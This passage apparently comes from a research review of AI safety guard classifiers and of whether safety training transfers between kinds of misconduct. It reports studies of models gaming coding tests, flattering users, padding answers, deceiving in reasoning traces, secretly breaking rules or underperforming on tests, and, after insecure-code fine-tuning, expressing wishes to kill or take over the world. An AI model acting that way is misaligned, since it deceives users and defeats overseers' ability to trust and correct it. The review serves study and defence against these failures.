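Iris had the advantage of being trained on the test's policy. The test was also harder than Shieldstral's in some respects, because it included borderline requests and the guards had to apply 14 categories at once instead of answering a question about one. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general-purpose model that was also given the policy in its prompt, scored 88.5% on requests and 80.3% on responses. A model can evidently apply most of this policy without special training on it.

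Results on public benchmarks suggest one reason for Shieldstral's difficulty. Ovalle and colleagues used two language models to find items whose original labels conflicted with Iris's policy, and removed about 16% of the items. A guard that follows the policy should then score much higher, because the conflicting labels no longer mark its answers as errors. The table gives the mean F1 before and after the removal.

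| Guard | Requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | 81.6% → 94.1% | 82.0% → 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 72.2% → 88.6% | 74.0% → 87.7% |
| Shieldstral | 81.9% → 87.4% | 85.3% → 90.4% |

Shieldstral improved by about 5 points, compared with 11 to 16 for the others. On one set of responses, from the Aegis 2.0 benchmark, its score fell from 85.0% to 82.9%. Shieldstral had probably learned how public datasets label harm and kept applying those definitions even when the policy in its prompt differed. The filtering also changed the proportion of harmful items, which may explain part of the pattern.

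### Nineteen guards in eight domains

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested guards on a much wider range of rules in *POLY-GUARD*. They collected more than 150 real policies from eight domains, including social media, finance, law and computer code, and extracted over 400 risk categories. Language models then wrote examples that break each rule and similar ones that comply. The table gives the F1 scores of five of the 19 guards in six areas. GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

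| Guard | Social media messaging | GDPR | Finance | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 76.8% | 74.5% | 85.9% | 62.9% | 49.0% | 83.9% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1% | 78.2% | 90.4% | 80.0% | 63.8% | 85.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7% | 64.4% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 51.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 46.7% | 50.9% | 46.9% | 46.0% | 50.0% | 51.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1% | 6.0% | 58.5% | 33.5% | 39.0% | 83.5% |

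Kang and colleagues conclude that guards specialise. LLM Guard did better than Granite Guardian on social media but 17 points worse on education, and the researchers suggest that Granite Guardian's training emphasised formal business content. Specialisation doesn't explain all of the variation, since most guards did poorly on code and well on cybersecurity.

Llama Guard 3 (1B) had the most even results in the table, scoring between 46% and 52% in every area, but this doesn't show general ability. Harmful and harmless examples were equally common, and a guard that flagged the same number of examples at random would get almost exactly the same scores. Kang and colleagues compare this guard with the larger version of Llama Guard 3 and conclude that smaller guards are not always worse. For this pair, the smaller guard's higher average F1 is weak evidence for that conclusion, because its scores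 are so close to chance.

They also tested four successive versions of Llama Guard using rules from Instagram, which Meta owns. The average F1 across 23 categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605. The score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, but the score for hate speech, a common category, peaked at 0.777 in version 3 and fell to 0.734 in version 4. That drop is small and has no margin of error, so it may be due to chance.

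The improvement on Instagram's rules did not extend to most other domains. Llama Guard 4 beat version 2 on social media but scored lower in all seven remaining domains, with the largest fall on GDPR. Some of version 2's scores came from flagging too much. In law, its F1 of 62.2% was lower than the 67% a guard would get by flagging everything. Even so, the comparison is little evidence that training on more risks makes a guard better at risks in general.

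A guard may score low on these tests because it cannot recognise a privacy violation or because its policy does not forbid one. Across all 19 guards, the average F1 on Instagram's rules was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. Nearly every guard's policy covers hate speech, but many probably don't cover fake profiles. Testing each guard with and without the relevant rule in its prompt would help distinguish these causes, at least for guards that can use rules given in a prompt.

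### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning helped code models deal with weaknesses outside their training, and it could help guards too. Sreedhar and colleagues tested this by training two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same safety dataset. One copy learned to give only the verdict. The other also learned to write a reasoning trace, using examples that a larger model had written after being told the correct answer.

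On ordinary safety benchmarks, reasoning made little difference, with an average F1 of 0.841 compared with 0.832. Two other tests used custom policies. DynaGuardrail includes bans on financial and tax advice, and CoSA describes situations where the usual rules may not apply, such as a game that permits slurs.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|
| Before guard training | 0.746 | 0.822 |
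| Trained on verdicts only | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Trained with reasoning | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| Trained with reasoning, 5,000 examples | 0.879 | 0.862 |
| The same, plus examples about staying on topic | 0.881 | 0.909 |

On DynaGuardrail, training on verdicts alone improved the score greatly, and adding reasoning to the training made almost no further difference. Sreedhar and colleagues note that the benchmark's categories overlap with those in the training data. CoSA is more informative because its policies can contradict the training. On CoSA, training on verdicts alone did not improve on the original model, while training with reasoning raised the score by 6 points. Reasoning ability alone was not enough either, since a reasoning version of the base model scored 0.822 without guard training.

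The added examples in the last row come from dialogues in which a chatbot must keep to permitted topics, and probably few of them concern harm. Adding them still raised the CoSA score by almost 5 points, perhaps because the guard practised applying whatever rule it was given.

The advantage was smaller with another base model, Gemma-3-4B, where reasoning raised the CoSA score from 0.818 to 0.837 but lowered the DynaGuardrail score from 0.844 to 0.830. CoSA also tests whether a guard can set aside a rule it has learned, which is different from recognising a harm it was never trained on.

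Reasoning also has drawbacks. In Sreedhar and colleagues' tests, it made the guard take 171% longer per message, or 35% longer when the reasoning traces were one sentence long. Ovalle and colleagues found that the scores of reasoning models tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to choose a threshold with few false alarms. When they set the threshold so that gpt-oss-safeguard-20B flagged at most 5% of harmless responses, it caught only 35.4% of the harmful ones.

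### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained three copies of a guard called LR-Guard, each on a different dataset, and tested each copy on all three datasets. LR-Guard learns from another guard that writes out the best case for a prompt being safe and for it being unsafe, then compares them. LR-Guard does this internally, without writing the text, which makes it about 19 times faster when it handles one prompt at a time. The table gives the results of one training run.

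| Trained on | Tested on | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 | 9.7% | 16.5% | 88.3% |
| Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | 12.1% | 17.9% | 83.3% |
| Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | 13.8% | 4.4% | 70.7% |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 13.4% | 6.1% | 89.1% |
| WildGuardMix | Aegis 2.0 | 6.0% | 40.1% | 82.4% |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 9.4% | 5.3% | 69.6% |
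| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 14.6% | 1.4% | 84.0% |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 37.4% | 6.6% | 73.2% |
| ToxicChat | Aegis 2.0 | 27.8% | 12.4% | 79.0% |

F1 is a poor measure of transfer here. The copy trained on WildGuardMix missed a smaller share of harmful prompts on ToxicChat than on its own dataset, and flagged a slightly smaller share of harmless ones, but its F1 was 69.6% instead of 89.1%. F1 fell because only about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are harmful, compared with about 44% of WildGuardMix's, so even a low rate of false alarms produced about three wrong flags for every four correct ones.

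On Aegis 2.0, the same copy's F1 fell by only 7 points, but it flagged 40.1% of harmless prompts, which would make it unusable in most products. The copy trained on ToxicChat instead missed 37.4% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix. The guards may have relied on features specific to their own datasets, as the jailbreak detectors did, or what counts as harmful may differ between the datasets.

Islam and colleagues did not leave out any harm category, and the three datasets cover many of the same subjects, so much of the trouble arose on familiar kinds of harm. To measure the effect of a new category separately, a researcher could train the guard on WildGuardMix without one category, such as fraud, and then test it on fraud prompts from the same dataset. This would keep the source and the labelling rules the same.

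## Transfer between different kinds of misconduct

Two types of software weakness, or two categories of harmful request, still have a lot in common. A more ambitious hope is that safety training could improve a model's conduct in general. If a model that learned to be honest in medical conversations also stopped cheating on programming tests, developers would have some protection against failures that nobody has described yet.

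### From health conversations to programming tests

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of transfer directly in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They trained two models with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing for each. Both models received the same data for 95% of the training. For the other 5%, one model continued with ordinary data, while the other was given health conversations and rewarded for beneficial behaviour, such as correcting an unsupported medical claim.

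The researchers then ran both models on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The table gives the four results they report individually, and higher scores mean better conduct. In the coding tasks, a model can pass the tests only by cheating.

| Test | Ordinary training | With health conversations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% | +26.4 |
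| Avoiding deception in the reasoning trace | 59.5% | 66.3% | +6.8 |
| Alignment questions | 94.0% | 98.3% | +4.3 |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% | +3.7 |

The health-trained model did better on 17 of the 19 tests, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. Fourteen of the gains were statistically significant, and one test showed a significant decline. The gain on general misalignment, the broadest of the four measures, was not significant (p = 0.27). The error bars reflect only the variation between test samples, so they don't show how much the results would change if the researchers trained the models again.

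The medical and programming tests may require the same traits, even though the subjects are very different. Jagadeesh and colleagues built their full training set around fifteen traits, including truthfulness and pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules. The second is close to a description of not cheating on a test. They accept that a shared tendency towards honesty may explain several of their results, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. The experiment is therefore better evidence of transfer to new settings than to new kinds of failure. A stricter test would remove honesty and rule-following from the training rewards and check whether the model still cheated less.

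### Rewards and refusals

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on conversations from twelve domains, including health, law and business. It did better than the ordinary model on 44 of 53 outside tests. It improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests, but on none of them when the researchers kept the same conversations and rewarded only general helpfulness and instruction-following. The rewards therefore mattered more than the subjects of the conversations.

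Refusals account for some of the improvement. The multi-domain model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2% for the ordinary model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. The researchers therefore also compared the models on just the requests that neither refused. The multi-domain model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 11 points.

Seven of those 20 tests measured traits that the training had rewarded. The average gain was 20 points on these seven and 6 on the other 13, a transfer ratio of about 0.3. Among the 13, the score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose by 21.8 points, but the score for avoiding deception in the reasoning trace fell by 0.3. The researchers give this breakdown only for the multi-domain model, so refusals might explain some of the health-trained model's 6.8-point gain on deception.

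The coding result also depends on how the researchers measure cheating. In a separate analysis of impossible coding tasks, the multi-domain model misbehaved in 47.3% of cases, compared with 49.7% for the ordinary model.

### Cheating, flattery and padding

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured transfer in both harmful and protective training. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. They studied three forms of it: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), length bias (padding answers because the reward model scores long ones higher) and code gaming (passing tests without solving the problem).

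A "hacker" model was trained to exploit a reward model. Training on code gaming alone raised the hacker model's sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy alone raised its code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. The starting rates come from a model that had no reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning itself, rather than learning to cheat, may account for part of these increases. Training another copy on the same coding tasks without the opportunities to cheat would show how much.

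While the hacker trained, a classifier called the auditor learned to recognise its exploits from the reward model's activations. The auditor estimates the probability A that an answer earned its reward honestly. When the researchers later train a new model, they multiply each reward R by a power of this probability:

adjusted reward = R × A^γ.

In one test, the auditor gave genuine answers an average A of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With γ = 2, a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.71 for a genuine answer with an average A, and to 0.04 for an exploit with an average A.

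Detection transferred well between sycophancy and length bias, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, compared with an average of about 0.82 for exploits of the type the auditor had trained on. When the auditor trained on code gaming and was tested on another type, or the reverse, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, little better than guessing. This may be because flattery and padding both appeal to whoever judges the answer, whereas code gaming exploits a test program.

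The next table shows how models behaved after training with each auditor.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length bias | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

An auditor trained on length bias reduced sycophancy by 30.3 points, which was 89% of the reduction from an auditor trained on sycophancy. The sycophancy auditor reduced code gaming by 13.1 points, which was 31% of the reduction from an auditor trained on code gaming.

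Even that 31% may not reflect any ability to recognise cheating. In a separate experiment with another model, Beigi and colleagues trained an auditor with randomly chosen negative examples. Its average AUC was only 0.58, yet code gaming was lower with this auditor (39.6%) than with none (56.9%). An inaccurate auditor may reduce gaming simply by shrinking rewards, which weakens the incentive to exploit them.

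### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Harmful training can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. Schreiber and Goldstein recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the model then expressed, in answers to unrelated questions, a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material.

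The original headline figure overstated how common the effect was. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model completed this with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. They counted only the difference between secure and insecure training, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

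Emergent misalignment recurred in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run. It also tended to appear late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8 of 40, before its behaviour outside that task had become significantly worse. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early would have avoided a significant effect while keeping at least 90% of what the model learned about the task. The test could have missed a smaller effect, but a model can evidently learn most of a narrow bad habit before the habit spreads.

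### Why the context of bad behaviour matters

The way training presents bad behaviour partly determines what a model learns from it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where they could frame a colleague for misconduct. Models trained without opportunities to cheat did not get worse in those scenarios.

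When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model learned to cheat but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. This fits the earlier result with educational code. If the prompt permits cheating, the model can learn to cheat without also learning to ignore what people want.

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model this attitude before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never trained on the documents, which is the opposite of what a developer relying on its stated views would have expected.

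### How far misconduct spreads

Emergent misalignment spreads to many kinds of misconduct, but not equally. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to make harmful recommendations.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that they could partly predict where misconduct would appear. Before harmful training, they measured how far the model's activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training prompts. After training, the model generally gave more harmful answers to closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training.

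The relationship is probably looser for individual prompts, because the researchers grouped prompts by distance and averaged the scores. They also report the layer of each model that gave the best correlation. For the datasets of bad advice, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may have made harmful answers easier to give. This does not explain the result for insecure code, where they found no such pattern.

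The format of the training data also mattered. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, emergent misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Distance in a model's activations therefore depends on format as well as subject.

### Does protection spread as well as harm?

Protection seems to carry over between kinds of misconduct in experiments by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and wrote good and bad answers for each combination. They trained models on bad answers from one combination and tested them on all twelve. Misconduct spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same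 subject. Further training on good answers from almost any combination reduced the misconduct to nearly zero.

But repairing a model is easier than teaching it to avoid a failure for the first time. The models had behaved well before the harmful training, so the good answers may only have restored that behaviour.

Repair can also look easier than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to repair a model trained on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid repair largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. A similar difference could affect other repair results, such as the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the effects of insecure code.

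The health study tested both harmful and beneficial training, but the two results are hard to compare. Training on bad medical advice lowered one model's score on alignment questions by 46 points, while beneficial health training raised another's by 4.3. Harm therefore appears to spread further, but the comparison model for the beneficial training already scored 94%, so the 4.3-point gain was 72% of the possible improvement. The two experiments also used different training methods and starting models.

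In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, training a model on code gaming raised its sycophancy by 22.5 points, while an auditor trained on code gaming lowered sycophancy by 17.6 points. In the other direction, training on sycophancy raised code gaming by 24.1 points, and a sycophancy auditor lowered it by 13.1. The increase was larger than the reduction in both cases, but the starting rates differed, and an auditor only adjusts rewards, whereas the model trained on misconduct practises it.

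A fairer experiment would start with a model that behaves badly about half the time, so it has equal room to improve or get worse. Researchers would train one copy on good answers and another on bad answers to the same questions, matched in number and length, then compare how much each copy changed on tests unlike the training questions. Askin and colleagues' paired answers would suit this well.

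Beneficial training may also limit how far the effects of later harmful training spread. After training on bad medical advice, Jagadeesh and colleagues' multi-domain model lost 7 points on alignment questions, compared with 46 for the other model. The multi-domain model still became much worse at giving medical advice. Because the other model had not been through this stage of reinforcement learning, the protection may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

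### Covert actions and ten familiar failures

Two other projects tested safety training in new situations, but only on the kinds of failure covered in training. In 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Their held-out tests used different situations but still measured covert actions.

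In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and privacy violations. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods for one failure at a time and tried them on small open models. Each agent tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers tested the resulting models on a benchmark the agents had never used. For all ten failures, the leading method improved on the untrained model.

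The researchers required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the training benchmarks. For example, they treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, because a remedy for one may not work for the other. The results therefore show transfer to new situations within a single kind of failure. Even this transfer required more than one training benchmark, since methods that the agents developed against only one did not generalise.

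Chen and colleagues also warn that fixing one failure can make another worse. When an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they had it address all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. Addressing them together is sensible for building a safer model, but it can't show how training against one failure affects the other nine. They could find out by comparing each small model's scores on the benchmarks for the other nine failures before and after training.

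The agents also need a benchmark for each failure, and new and rare failures often don't have one. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the likely failures of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier generations, so that researchers can build the benchmarks in advance.
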